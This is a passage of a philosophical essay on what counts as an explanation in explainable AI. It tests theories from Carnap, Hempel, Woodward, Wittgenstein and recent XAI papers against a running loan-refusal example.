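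The loan example has an exact parallel to the lost keys. The lender would not have refused the applicant if she had never applied, but no one would accept that as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation excludes it because whether she applied isn't a variable in the lender's formula. Income is a variable, and "you would have been approved on an income of 300,000" is true but silly. The requirement to find the smallest change rules that statement out.

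Hodges foresees such moves. He says that modifying a definition, narrowing its scope or distinguishing kinds of explanation is the game philosophers have been playing all along. But people may want a definition for different purposes. A philosopher who wants to know what explanation is has to deal with libel, car crashes and mathematics. A lender may only need a standard that works for refusal letters, and a case from libel law is no objection to that standard.

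People who do want a more general definition can often repair an existing one. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) starts from a standard formal definition on which facts that the recipient already knows can't be part of an explanation. The theory also treats everyone as knowing every mathematical truth, so no mathematical fact could explain anything. For example, it would treat an applicant who has the lender's formula but hasn't done the sum as already knowing that it comes to 4. Halpern solves this by allowing "impossible" worlds, in which mathematical truths can fail, so that someone can be uncertain about them.

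Such repairs don't answer Hodges's further complaint that none of the leading philosophical theories gives a straightforward way to produce or test explanations in XAI. He doesn't think the field needs one, though, because he regards explanation as a red herring.

### What a stipulated definition has to preserve

The reply to Hodges relies on a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". His example was "fish", a word people once applied to whales as well. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that was more useful for stating general truths about animals. The fact that sailors called whales fish was no objection to the new concept, because an explication is a proposal to use a word in a certain way, which can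 be more or less suitable for its purpose but can't be false.

Carnap's four criteria for a good replacement are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only once the replacement meets the other three. Similarity ties the replacement to the use of the old concept that a preliminary clarification has picked out, while the other criteria make sure that it is an improvement.

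*Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to describe their own behaviour, acknowledges the debate over what makes a good explanation and adopts a standard that suits its purpose. It counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. For example, a model's explanation might be that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a safety auditor can use it to predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. The standard also provides a score that can be used in training, based on how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's sampled behaviour.

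This is the define-first plan on a small scale, with a stated standard, a test and a method built to do well on it. It is fruitful in Carnap's sense. The inspector could also test the two-year rule this way, by asking people to predict the lender's decisions from the rule and counting how often they were right, though she would first have to decide which applicants count as "related".

But people who ask why want more than prediction. Suppose the lender published a list of every possible applicant and the decision each would receive. Anyone with the list could predict every decision perfectly. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what to expect, but the refused applicant would learn only that people like her get refused, not why.

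A definition can also be exact but useless. The lender could define an explanation as any text that names at least one input. An inspector could check this in seconds, but a letter containing only the word "Income" would pass. The definition is exact and simple, but it fails because it isn't similar to anything people want from an explanation.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the classic objection to explication in 1963. He argued that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one doesn't help someone puzzled by the original, because it changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Engineers who adopt a technical sense among themselves can mostly ignore this objection. It matters more when a lender tells the public that every refusal comes with an explanation, because people will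 take the word in its ordinary sense even if the technical documentation defines it differently.

A stipulated definition of "explanation" therefore only has to preserve the uses that the promise relied on. If applicants want explanations so that they can challenge refusals or do better next time, whatever meets the definition should let them do that. Otherwise the lender should choose another word or state what it has left out.

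This is a problem for the strictest version of the define-first view. To judge whether a proposed definition preserves the right uses, people must already be able to tell, at least in clear cases, what would serve as an explanation. The inspector can see without a definition that "Income" explains nothing, and she has to see this to reject the definition that would count it as an explanation.

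## The case for borrowing a theory of scientific explanation

Nobody who needs a definition of "explanation" has to start from nothing. Philosophers of science have argued over theories of explanation since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern debate. Hodges took the resulting pile of counterexamples as a warning. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think XAI researchers have been reinventing the wheel, and that four existing theories apply to neural networks just as they apply to anything else scientists study. (A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units, called nodes, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result.)

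### Four theories

Hempel and Oppenheim's theory is the deductive-nomological one, from the Greek word for law. On this theory, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and particular facts:

- Laws: L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ
- Conditions: C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ
- Therefore: E, the explanandum

The premises must be true, the deduction must be valid, and it must need at least one of the laws. For example, a steel bearing rolls across a flat table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has just brought a magnet close to it. The loan refusal fits the same pattern:

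- Law: the lender's software gives every applicant a score of 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments + years in the job.
- Law: the software refuses every applicant who scores below 5.
- Conditions: this applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has spent one year in her job.
- Therefore: the software refuses her.

So the lender's formula, together with the applicant's details, explains the refusal. The two-year rule explains it only if the lender adds the missing qualification. The feature attribution adds up to her score but contains no general statement. The refusal doesn't follow from the counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened with other inputs.

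Hempel added the inductive-statistical theory for events that laws make probable but not certain. For example, a patient's mutated *BRCA1* gene explains why she has breast cancer, because the mutation makes the disease more likely. Hempel required the probability to be very high, while Erasmus and colleagues seem to require only that the explanans raise it.

In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, rather than constructing an argument. That structure consists of causal processes and their interactions. A sound wave is a causal process because it carries its structure continuously through space. Noise-cancelling headphones work through a causal interaction, in which a sound wave meets its inverse.

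The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, say that we explain a phenomenon by identifying, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce it. An explanation of how cells make proteins would include ribosomes and messenger RNA (entities) and the binding of one to the other (an activity).

### Explanations that nobody can follow

Erasmus and colleagues apply all four to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a hospital trial its category matched the experts' 90 per cent of the time.

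To explain one classification deductively, they would list every weight in the network (a parameter that controls the strength of a signal), the layout of the connections and the numbers that encode the image. From these and the rule that the network picks the most probable category, they would deduce the classification. For a statistical explanation, they infer the network's accuracy from facts about its training. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the signals from node to node. A new mechanist can describe the same nodes as entities and their signalling as activities. One could also describe the electronic circuits, but they see no need to unless the classifications turn out to depend on something at that level.

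Such an explanation would be far too long for anyone to follow. They reply that explanation is "indefeasible" by complexity, meaning that added complexity never stops something from being an explanation. If the refusal follows from a law, it also follows from any larger set of true laws that together entail that law. If the lender's formula had three thousand terms, the refusal would still follow from it in the same sense. Likewise, a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. They regard a statistical explanation as poorer, but still of the same kind, if further facts lower the probability of the explanandum.

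They use this to argue against the common belief that accurate models are less explainable because they are more complex. In their view, complexity instead reduces understanding. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and grasp that explanation, and whether they grasp it depends partly on them. An accurate account that the applicant can't follow is therefore still an explanation, contrary to Köhl's definition.

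The thesis is hard to deny for deduction, but only because the deductive theory's requirements are so weak. The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave the example of salt that dissolves after someone has put a hex on it. All hexed salt dissolves, so the dissolving follows from a true generalization, even though the hex is irrelevant. Similarly, the lender's software refuses every cat owner who scores below 5, so a cat owner's refusal follows from that generalization and her score. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant additions can make an explanation much worse, but they still count it as an explanation. An inspector who adopted their view would have to accept that a refusal letter mentioning the cat explains the decision, and could object to the letter only on other grounds.

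### Making one explanation from another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher don't expect a doctor to be content with a list of weights. The doctor needs an interpretation, which they define as something one does to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. Palacio and colleagues use "interpretation" differently.

In the loan case, for example, restricting the deduction from the lender's formula to people who earn 30,000 and have missed one payment gives the qualified two-year rule. In their terms, the new explanation is local relative to the old one, because it explains a subset of the decisions that the formula explains. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation, which one can restrict to pairs of bodies that include the Earth.

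An interpretation can also replace the terms of an explanation. If an explanation of a classification mentions a variable *v*, and *v* turns out to stand for tissue that looks white on the scan, that description can replace *v* throughout. This is called a total interpretation because it changes every part of the explanation, including the explanandum. A partial interpretation might keep the explanandum and supply a different explanans, or merely find a shorter deduction.

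Finally, an analyst can approximate. If the lender's formula had three thousand terms, the analyst could look for a short formula whose scores were close to the lender's, for instance by keeping the squared differences small. They say that LIME and SHAP often restrict and approximate at once.

This is a useful account of what post-hoc methods are for. The inspector can also use it to ask how the lender got from the full explanation to the short one. If the lender restricted the full explanation, as with the qualified two-year rule, that introduced nothing false. But an approximation may be false, and Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, so it is unclear why an approximation would still count as one.

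### Páez's objections

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that none of the four theories fits deep neural networks. He considers the claim that such networks are always explainable trivial if an explanation is the set of causes and states, known or unknown, that produced an output, because every output has those. If an explanation is instead a true text describing those causes and states, he thinks the claim is false, because nobody can always supply one.

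Erasmus and colleagues had already set aside the trivial reading, on which explanations exist whether or not anyone gives them. They say that calls for XAI are not calls for explanations in that sense, and that they themselves are concerned with the explanations scientists actually give. So the dispute is about whether the true explanatory text is available.

Páez first denies that a trained model contains any laws. Hempel held that a finite list of particular facts is not a law, even when it is written as one sentence. "The weight on income is 2" is a particular fact about one lender's software, and a list of a million such facts would still not be a law.

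He is right about the list, but the model is also a function that gives a score to any applicant whatever, including people who haven't applied yet. Páez himself calls models "akin to a law of nature" when he argues that these theories, which explain particular facts, can't explain a whole model. The deduction can also survive his objection if the weights move from the laws to the conditions:

- Law: any properly working program of this design multiplies each input by its stored weight, adds the results, and refuses if the total is below its stored threshold.
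- Conditions: this program is working properly, its weights are 2, −3 and 1, its threshold is 5, and the applicant's inputs are 3, 1 and 1.
- Therefore: the program refuses her.

For a network, the law would state what each node does with its inputs. A critic could object that this law describes a human design rather than nature, or that it comes close to defining the design. These objections affect whether Hempel would have called it a law, but they matter little to whether the refusal follows.

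His next objection is that nobody can tie the parameters of an opaque model to the features of its inputs. In the lender's formula, a missed payment always subtracts three points. In a network, the effect of changing one input depends on the others, because the nodes apply nonlinear functions. A deduction doesn't require each weight to have a meaning, so Erasmus and colleagues can treat this as an obstacle to understanding. Still, if the applicant asked how her income affected the decision, a list of weights would contain the answer, but she couldn't easily find it there.

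Páez also says that nobody can verify the weights, since there is no direct access to the hidden layers between input and output. He appeals to the statistical problem of identifiability, in which many different settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well, and it may be impossible to tell from the training data which of them a given model has.

The lender's formula has a simple version of this problem. Someone who sees only the decisions can't distinguish it from 4 × income − 6 × missed payments + 2 × years in the job with a bar of 10, because doubling the weights and the bar leaves every decision the same. The lender's engineer can still open the file and read the weights 2, −3 and 1, because identifiability only limits what people can infer about the weights from data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers with full access to a network know its weights exactly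 and can change any of its internal values, but still don't understand the network.

So the claim that the weights are inaccessible is false for developers, though often true for everyone else. An applicant or outside auditor who can't open the file has to trust what the lender says about the premises of the deduction. Even a developer can't tell just from knowing the weights which shorter description of the network's workings is correct.

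The objection to the statistical theory is stronger. Hempel wanted to show why a particular event was to be expected. Saying that a reliable cat detector will very probably recognise a cat only repeats that the detector is reliable. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the network's accuracy instead of a particular event, but that changes what is being explained. Páez also complains that they don't show how details of the training could serve as statistical laws.

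A convenient way to keep such cases apart is to classify explanations, as *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) does, by both the part of machine learning that needs explaining and the part that does the explaining. Using the training procedure to explain how well a model performs is legitimate, but it doesn't explain to a patient why the network classified her tissue as dense.

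Páez argues against the two causal theories on the grounds that nodes exchange numbers, not physical quantities, so talk of signals is only an analogy. The computer's circuits involve real causes, but he thinks they can't be matched to the mathematics. This seems too strong, because engineers design computers so that physical states stand for numbers, and a programmer who changes a stored weight can change the output. He is right that Salmon's theory fits arithmetic poorly, since it requires something to travel through space. But Páez also suggests a more natural choice, the philosopher James Woodward's theory, which defines causes by what would happen if someone changed them.

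### The flagpole and what would have happened otherwise

Philosophers already had their own reasons for wanting a theory of explanation to include causes. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But we can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length just as well, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

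The lender's formula allows the same kind of deduction. From a score of 4, an income of 30,000 and one missed payment, we can deduce that the applicant has been in her job for one year. But her score doesn't explain why she changed jobs a year ago. A causal theory easily accounts for this, because her time in the job affects her score and not the other way round.

Causes can run in one direction in an algorithm and in the opposite direction in the world. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the program's output, even though it doesn't explain the pole's height. Likewise, a diagnostic model can output "measles" because of a rash, while in the patient the measles caused the rash.

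Woodward's theory, often called manipulationist, relies on interventions. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only by way of X. To explain why Y has the value it has, one gives the actual value of X and a generalization about how Y changes with X. The generalization has to meet these conditions:

1. It is true, or approximately true.
2. It gives the actual value of Y for the actual value of X.
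3. It correctly gives a different value of Y for at least one other value of X that an intervention could bring about.

Erasmus and colleagues decided against this theory because Woodward also wants explanations to be deep or satisfying, which they think is irrelevant to whether something can be explained. Others, including Stefan Buijsman, have applied it to AI. Páez quotes Buijsman as writing that a counterfactual "is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". On this view, an explanation of a model is a generalization that matches the model's output for the actual input, within a chosen margin of error, and for at least one input that leads to a different output.

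The lender's formula passes easily, and so does "for people with your income and one missed payment, the score is 3 plus the years in the job". A bare counterfactual, such as "with two years in the job you would have scored 5", fails. She might infer from it that each extra year adds a point. That is true of this formula, but in a network a third year might lower the score, and she couldn't tell that from the counterfactual. The attribution also fails, because it ranks the inputs without showing how other values would have changed the score.

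The unqualified two-year rule is hard to classify. It is right about the applicant as she is and about what would happen if she had two years in the job, so it meets the second and third conditions. Whether it meets the first depends on how many neighbours a rule can get wrong and still be approximately true.

There is some evidence for preferring generalizations. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants who saw only counterfactuals did no better than participants who saw no explanation, either at picking out the decisive factor or at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules got better at picking out the factor but not at predicting, which is the task a good generalization should help with most. The rules may not have helped with prediction because each covered a single decision.

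The theory also counts one explanation as deeper than another if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. This favours generalizations that are more accurate and cover more cases, and it can favour more abstract ones. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, then "it pecked because the light was red" is deeper than "it pecked because the light was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red. But "it pecked because it saw something red, or got food, or felt a tickle" isn't an improvement, because food and tickling had nothing to do with this peck, even if they also make the pigeon peck.

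On Buijsman's version, an explanation can be deeper because it covers several models. One image classifier recognised a fish called the tench partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it. The explanation is that a model will use anything that tends to accompany the right answer in its training data. The same explanation covers a recruitment system that rejects women because few of the engineers in its data were women.

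In the loan case, these criteria rank the lender's formula above the qualified rule because the formula covers everyone. By the same criteria, the imaginary list of every possible applicant and the decision each would receive is shallow. It is perfectly accurate, but its entries are as concrete as they could be and it doesn't carry over to any other lender's model. However, part of the reason for preferring abstract variables is that people can keep track of only a few things at a time, so a theory that had seemed independent of the audience partly depends on it.

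Páez also worries that counterfactual methods usually change one input and hold the rest fixed. This is harmless if the question is what the lender's software would do, but riskier if the question is what would happen to the applicant, because a person who stays in a job for another year may also get a raise or miss another payment. Woodward's theory can handle both questions, but answering the second requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which the lender's formula does not provide.

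### Explaining the steps as well as the outputs

A generalization about inputs and outputs leaves out what happens in between. Suppose a second lender has bought the complete list of the first lender's applicants and decisions, and its software looks people up in that list, so the two lenders always agree. "It takes off three points for each missed payment" would predict both lenders' decisions, but it describes how only the first lender's software works.

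Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. For a network, this means that the values the explanation predicts at each layer are close to the ones the network computes. They want mechanistic interpretability to aim at explanatory faithfulness.

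Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their requirements from Salmon, Woodward and other philosophers of causal explanation. They require a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous chain of causes from input to output, unlike explanations that cite correlations, purposes or general laws. A deduction from laws would therefore not qualify just by being a deduction, although Erasmus and colleagues, who also borrow from the philosophy of science, count it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of explanation belong to other research, but they don't claim that those kinds are useless.

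Their approach addresses the remaining part of Páez's objection, that a list of weights isn't yet an account of how the network works. They expect the important variables, which they call features, to be neither weights nor single nodes. Researchers have to propose features and test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. This could fail if a network relies on concepts that people can't grasp. They conjecture that it won't fail, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they offer no argument for it. Erasmus and colleagues don't need the principle, because for them an explanation that no human could understand is still an explanation.

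### Which explanation the applicant gets

A borrowed theory gives the inspector something definite to check. If she adopts Woodward's, she can reject a refusal letter that only lists three attributions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would let her reject a surrogate model that reaches the same decisions as the original by different steps.

Borrowing a theory of scientific explanation requires choosing one first, and Räz notes that decades of work have not produced one that philosophers generally accept. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, want medical XAI to draw on the philosophy of science but doubt that a single account of causation would be enough. A doctor in an emergency looks for an immediate cause that treatment can change, while doctors practising preventive medicine look for distant ones, such as diet or genes. They conclude that explanations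 of medical AI will also need to take several forms.

Choosing one theory would still leave the lender with several explanations of the same refusal. On Woodward's theory, it could tell the applicant any of these:

- For people with your income and one missed payment, the score is 3 plus the years in the job.
- For people with your income and one year in the job, the score is 7 minus 3 for each missed payment.
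- For people with one missed payment and one year in the job, the score is twice the income (in tens of thousands) minus 2.

All three generalizations are true, and each gives her score of 4 and correctly describes a change that would have brought approval. The one about missed payments would be most useful to her if she wants to know why her neighbour got a loan, and the one about years in the job if she is thinking of changing employers again.

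Räz shows how a more specific question can narrow the range of relevant information. "Why did I get this decision?" could concern anything in the history that led to it, including how the lender built its model. "Why was I refused and not approved?" concerns what separates refusals from approvals in general. An answer to "Which applicants close to me would have been approved?" would leave out most of the formula. Each question calls for different information, all of which could satisfy the same theory of explanation. The loan officer would have to ask the applicant which question she has in mind.

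## The case that explanation is description in conversation

Capone and Bertolaso would expect the loan officer to have to ask the applicant what she wants to know. In their view, an explanation is a description that one person offers another, and it works if the recipient knows what to do with it. Nobody is going to find a theory of explanation, and the officer doesn't need one to answer the applicant.

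They argue against two groups of researchers. One looks for a technical definition of "explanation". The other starts from the user but still expects to find the explanation inside the algorithm or to extract it from its outputs.

### An ordinary word

Their argument against defining the word first goes like this:

1. Researchers who look for the definition assume that an ordinary word has one technical meaning.
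2. The definitions they propose almost always make an explanation a description, a piece of discourse or a presentation of information.
3. What is enough to explain something varies with the question and the person asking.
4. So an explanation is basically a list of facts, which becomes an explanation to the extent that its users know what to do with it.
5. The word therefore needs no single definition, and a theory of explanation like the theories of physics is "unthinkable".

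Capone and Bertolaso illustrate how explanations vary with a product recommendation and a refused loan. A customer who wonders why a website suggests certain products may be satisfied with a few facts about past purchases. A refused applicant needs much more data, and sometimes technical knowledge. Capone and Bertolaso say that the word "explanation", though vague, works normally in both cases, as it does in conversation between two people. They deny that this is relativism.

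The lender's formula fits the idea that facts become explanations through use, because the formula helps only an applicant who can do the algebra.

However, the variation is not enough to prove their point. The meaning of "explanation" may simply depend on context, like that of "enough money", in which case a single definition could cover both the recommendation and the loan.

The claim about existing definitions is also weaker than it looks. Even if every definition makes an explanation a kind of description, it doesn't follow that explanations are only descriptions. Every definition of "knife" makes a knife an object, but the rest of the definition distinguishes knives from other objects. Similarly, the Oxford dictionary entry that Doran and colleagues quote defines an explanation as a statement or account "that makes something clear", and the quoted phrase distinguishes explanations from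 other statements.

Capone and Bertolaso cite Doran and colleagues for the idea that explanations are descriptions, but Doran and colleagues treat descriptions only as raw material for explanations. Rules, for example, show how a system decides, but not why. Capone and Bertolaso arguably mean much the same when they say that facts become an explanation once a user knows what to do with them. But they regard this as the normal way to explain things, while Doran and colleagues call it dangerous to leave the reasoning to users.

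*Can we do better explanations?* (Ribera and Lapedriza, 2019) treats explanation as conversation. It proposes that AI systems follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk. A speaker should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. The paper also recommends different explanations for different people. Developers would inspect the model or a simpler stand-in for it. Experts such as doctors would question the system in a dialogue or explore a visualization. An applicant would get several counterfactuals and choose the most useful one.

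Capone and Bertolaso could accept all of that. But Ribera and Lapedriza also call defining an explanation "the starting point for creating explainable models", which is close to the view that Capone and Bertolaso reject. Ribera and Lapedriza tailor the amount of information and the wording to the audience, but they apply the maxim about truth and evidence equally to everyone. A lender who knew about the neighbour could not honestly tell any applicant the two-year rule without qualification. So even people who think of explaining as conversation may want some general rules for it.

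The remaining citation is to Krishnan's *Against Interpretability*, for the idea that an explanation is the exposition of a series of information. Three works are weak evidence for "almost always". Al-Shedivat defines an explanation as a model that approximates another model, a definition that doesn't involve discourse.

### Wittgenstein's remarks in context

Capone and Bertolaso rely heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein and quote two of the numbered remarks in his *Philosophical Investigations*. In §87, he says that an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding. In §109, he says, "We must do away with all explanation, and description alone must take its place."

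The second quotation is advice to philosophers, though it sounds like a slogan for their view. Wittgenstein has just said that his investigations can't be scientific. He then says that the problems he has in mind aren't empirical, and that we solve them by arranging what we have always known, not by giving new information. The Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker reads the surrounding remarks as a diagnosis of what was wrong with the conception of philosophy in Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus*. The applicant, by contrast, has an empirical question, why the software refused her, and she needs new information to answer it.

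§109 does not equate explanation with description either. Wittgenstein tells philosophers to replace explanation with description, which would be pointless if the two were the same.

Capone and Bertolaso could still use §109 to guide their own inquiry, by describing how people use the word "explanation" instead of putting forward a theory of what explanation is. They do recommend looking at how people use the word. But Wittgenstein adds in §124 that philosophy may not interfere with the actual use of language, and in §128 that if anyone tried to advance philosophical theses, everyone would agree to them. Many people would disagree that explanations are only descriptions. A customer who complains "you've described what happened, but you haven't explained it" is using the word in an ordinary way.

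The remark in §87 is about explaining what a word means. Someone explains the name "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener could ask what counts as Egypt or who the Israelites were, and then ask similar questions about the words in the answer. Wittgenstein replies that the explanation doesn't have to be final. It only has to prevent the misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine. His *Blue Book* also opens by asking what an explanation of a word's meaning is.

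If the applicant asks what the lender means by "missed payment" and the officer says that it includes phone bills, the officer has given the kind of explanation §87 describes. When she asks why the lender refused her, she may only lack a fact, without having misunderstood anything. Part of the remark still applies, because an answer about the refusal can be good enough without explaining why the bar is 5 and not 6, but this doesn't make the answer a mere description.

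In *Aphorism 81-88 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Lois Shawver writes that an explanation can prevent a misunderstanding only for people with enough training to understand it, and that more explanations can't replace that training. Her comment supports Capone and Bertolaso better than the lines they quote. The formula is useful to people who have learned algebra, and a heatmap is useful to people who have learned to read its colours.

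Wittgenstein's best-known argument that a word can work without a definition comes earlier, in §§65–71, which they don't quote. He asks what all games have in common. Many involve competition, but patience doesn't. In ball games people usually win or lose, but not when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. He says that actual games have overlapping similarities, like the resemblances between members of a family, but nothing that they all share. In the remark that opens Shawver's *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, an imaginary critic objects that someone who can't say where the concept ends doesn't really know what they mean by "game". Wittgenstein's example in §88 suggests an answer, since the instruction "Stand roughly here" is inexact but may work perfectly well.

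"Explanation" could easily be a word like "game", with no single feature common to everything it covers. People explain refusals, jokes, the rules of chess and how to fill in a form. Explaining a refusal may involve citing causes, but explaining the rules of chess doesn't, and explaining how to fill in a form mostly means giving instructions. This variety is a better argument against a single definition than Capone and Bertolaso's. They can't easily combine the two, though, because theirs depends on nearly all explanations having something in common.

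The argument from games doesn't rule out definitions for particular uses. In §69 Wittgenstein says we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose". His example is the pace, which people could use as a measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres. Shawver, in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, imagines someone stipulating that by "game" they mean something with a score and a definite winner. In §132 Wittgenstein also allows reforms of terminology that prevent misunderstandings in practice. Correia, in *Analysis and explanation in the Philosophical Investigations*, similarly takes Wittgenstein's target to be certain idealizations about philosophy, not analysis in particular.

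A regulator might define "explanation" for a special purpose, such as specifying what lenders owe refused applicants. That definition would be an explication in Carnap's sense, and Wittgenstein gives no reason to object to it unless the regulator claims to have discovered what explanation really is.

### Looking for the explanation inside the algorithm

Capone and Bertolaso think that researchers who start from the user often make a different mistake, which is to stop looking for a definition and look for the explanation itself in the algorithm's internal workings. They call this a mentalist prejudice, the idea that hidden mental processes lie behind the words we use for our behaviour and correspond to that behaviour one to one. If that were right, explaining an algorithm would mean looking inside it.

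Capone and Bertolaso argue that nobody explains their own behaviour with a causal account of their internal states. When people are asked to explain themselves, they are expected to give a justification, and they always give it after the fact. Individuals are "extremely opaque" but still manage to explain themselves, so explanation can't require inner transparency. Capone and Bertolaso add that a picture of a function in many dimensions wouldn't obviously help anyone understand how it arrived at a prediction. They also argue that there is no theory to find inside machine-learning algorithms, because people mostly use them where only probabilistic predictions are available.

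They are right that some of what the applicant may want isn't in the software, such as the lender's reasons for its penalties or a theory of why people default. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) support the last point in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which describes an AI system as an instrument for analysing data, not a theory, and says that it can only answer questions whose answers are in the data.

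People sometimes explain their behaviour by its causes. Someone who says "I snapped at you because I hadn't slept" is describing an internal state and needn't be claiming that snapping was justified. An engineer who asks why the software approved someone with a score of 2 wants to find a fault, so a justification wouldn't help her.

The comparison with people also depends on what "post hoc" means. Ribera and Lapedriza report a similar claim by Zachary Lipton, that human explanations are always post hoc. If this only means that people explain their actions afterward, it is mostly true, but it doesn't make the causes of those actions irrelevant. If it means that people make up their explanations without regard to the causes, it would support Capone and Bertolaso more, but it needs evidence.

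Suppose a clerk refuses the applicant on a whim and later tells her that her score was too low. If she finds out about the whim, she will call the score an excuse. She can't look inside his head, but she can ask whether he approved other people with the same score. An inspector who suspects the software can make the same check, and she may also be able to open the file. The fact that no one can look inside a clerk's head is no reason for her not to open it.

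Capone and Bertolaso compare the search for explanations inside algorithms to a mistake they think early AI researchers made, citing Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized that research. Much early AI consisted of programs that manipulated readable symbols according to explicit rules, and it may have been a mistake to think that human intelligence works this way. But Emmert-Streib and colleagues point out that some of these programs came close to the ideal of explainability. Whether or not people think by following rules, the programs did, and a reader could find those rules by looking inside. The lender's formula is readable for the same reason.

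A further difficulty is that Capone and Bertolaso begin by accepting what they call Miller's minimal definition of XAI, an "explanatory agent revealing underlying causes to its or another agent's decision making". By this definition, XAI includes looking for causes inside an algorithm.

They could reply that the definition only identifies the field and doesn't settle what will satisfy the person who asks for an explanation. They could also use "cause" loosely enough to include a person's reasons. The first reply seems reasonable, but it partly supports the define-first view, because if an explainable system has to reveal causes, the inspector already has one requirement from a definition.

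Capone and Bertolaso don't object to transparency as such. They expect people to be able to inspect the parameters of some algorithms. In other cases, they say, we should rely on a post-hoc explanation "able to convince us of the algorithm's work". They don't discuss the possibility that an explanation can be convincing but false.

### A different conclusion from language games

Capone and Bertolaso describe explaining as a language game, Wittgenstein's term for using words as part of a human activity. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, also starts from language games but applies the idea to the words an algorithm uses rather than to the word "explanation".

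One of Demichelis's examples is an image classifier that associated "wolf" with snow because all the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. He compares this to a story by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its position. A classifier that learns from labelled pictures has the same problem, since nothing in a picture shows which part the label refers to.

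People also learn words from examples, and Demichelis follows Wittgenstein in denying that strict rules govern how we use them. Any such rule would need interpretation, which would require another rule, and so on. Engineers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down rules for recognising things such as cats. Demichelis argues that it therefore makes no sense to ask afterwards what rule the network follows when it calls something a cat.

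Demichelis concludes that full explainability is out of reach. By "explainability" he means the complete absence of ambiguity found in mathematics. He prefers to speak of "interpretability", which can be partial. He still thinks it would be unacceptable for developers not to try to interpret their systems, given that some of these systems discriminate against people.

Two readings of Wittgenstein lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Capone and Bertolaso think "explanation" is vague and useful as it stands. Demichelis gives the related word "explainability" an exact meaning and finds that nothing meets it. Wittgenstein's remarks support Capone and Bertolaso here, since he says that "inexact" doesn't mean "unusable" and that an explanation needn't be final. Demichelis agrees that inexactness makes natural language practical, but he doesn't apply this to "explainability".

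His argument also moves too quickly from people to networks. Even if nobody can state the rule by which people apply the word "cat", a trained network has a rule, because it computes its label from its weights and the numbers that encode the picture. That rule is far too long for a person to follow. Demichelis himself says that we could see all the calculations and still not comprehend them, which is a problem of understanding, as Erasmus and colleagues also emphasise.

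The wolf example suggests that inexact explanations can succeed. "It goes by the snow" doesn't describe every calculation, but a user who hears it can understand why the classifier might mistake a snowy landscape for a picture of a wolf, and the developer knows to add pictures of wolves without snow to the training data.

Demichelis makes a similar point with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map as large as their empire. Later generations find the map useless, because maps are useful only if they leave things out. Demichelis says a model that explains another model is also useful only if it leaves things out. If so, we can't deny that an account explains something just because it is incomplete.

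### Facts that a user can use

An obvious objection to Capone and Bertolaso is that many descriptions explain nothing. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she applied on a Tuesday, that the form had four pages and that the branch has a green door, but none of this would explain the refusal.

They can answer that these facts aren't an explanation because she wouldn't know what to do with them. But that condition is too weak. If the lender instead sent her the address and opening hours of its complaints office, she would know exactly what to do with them but still not know why it refused her.

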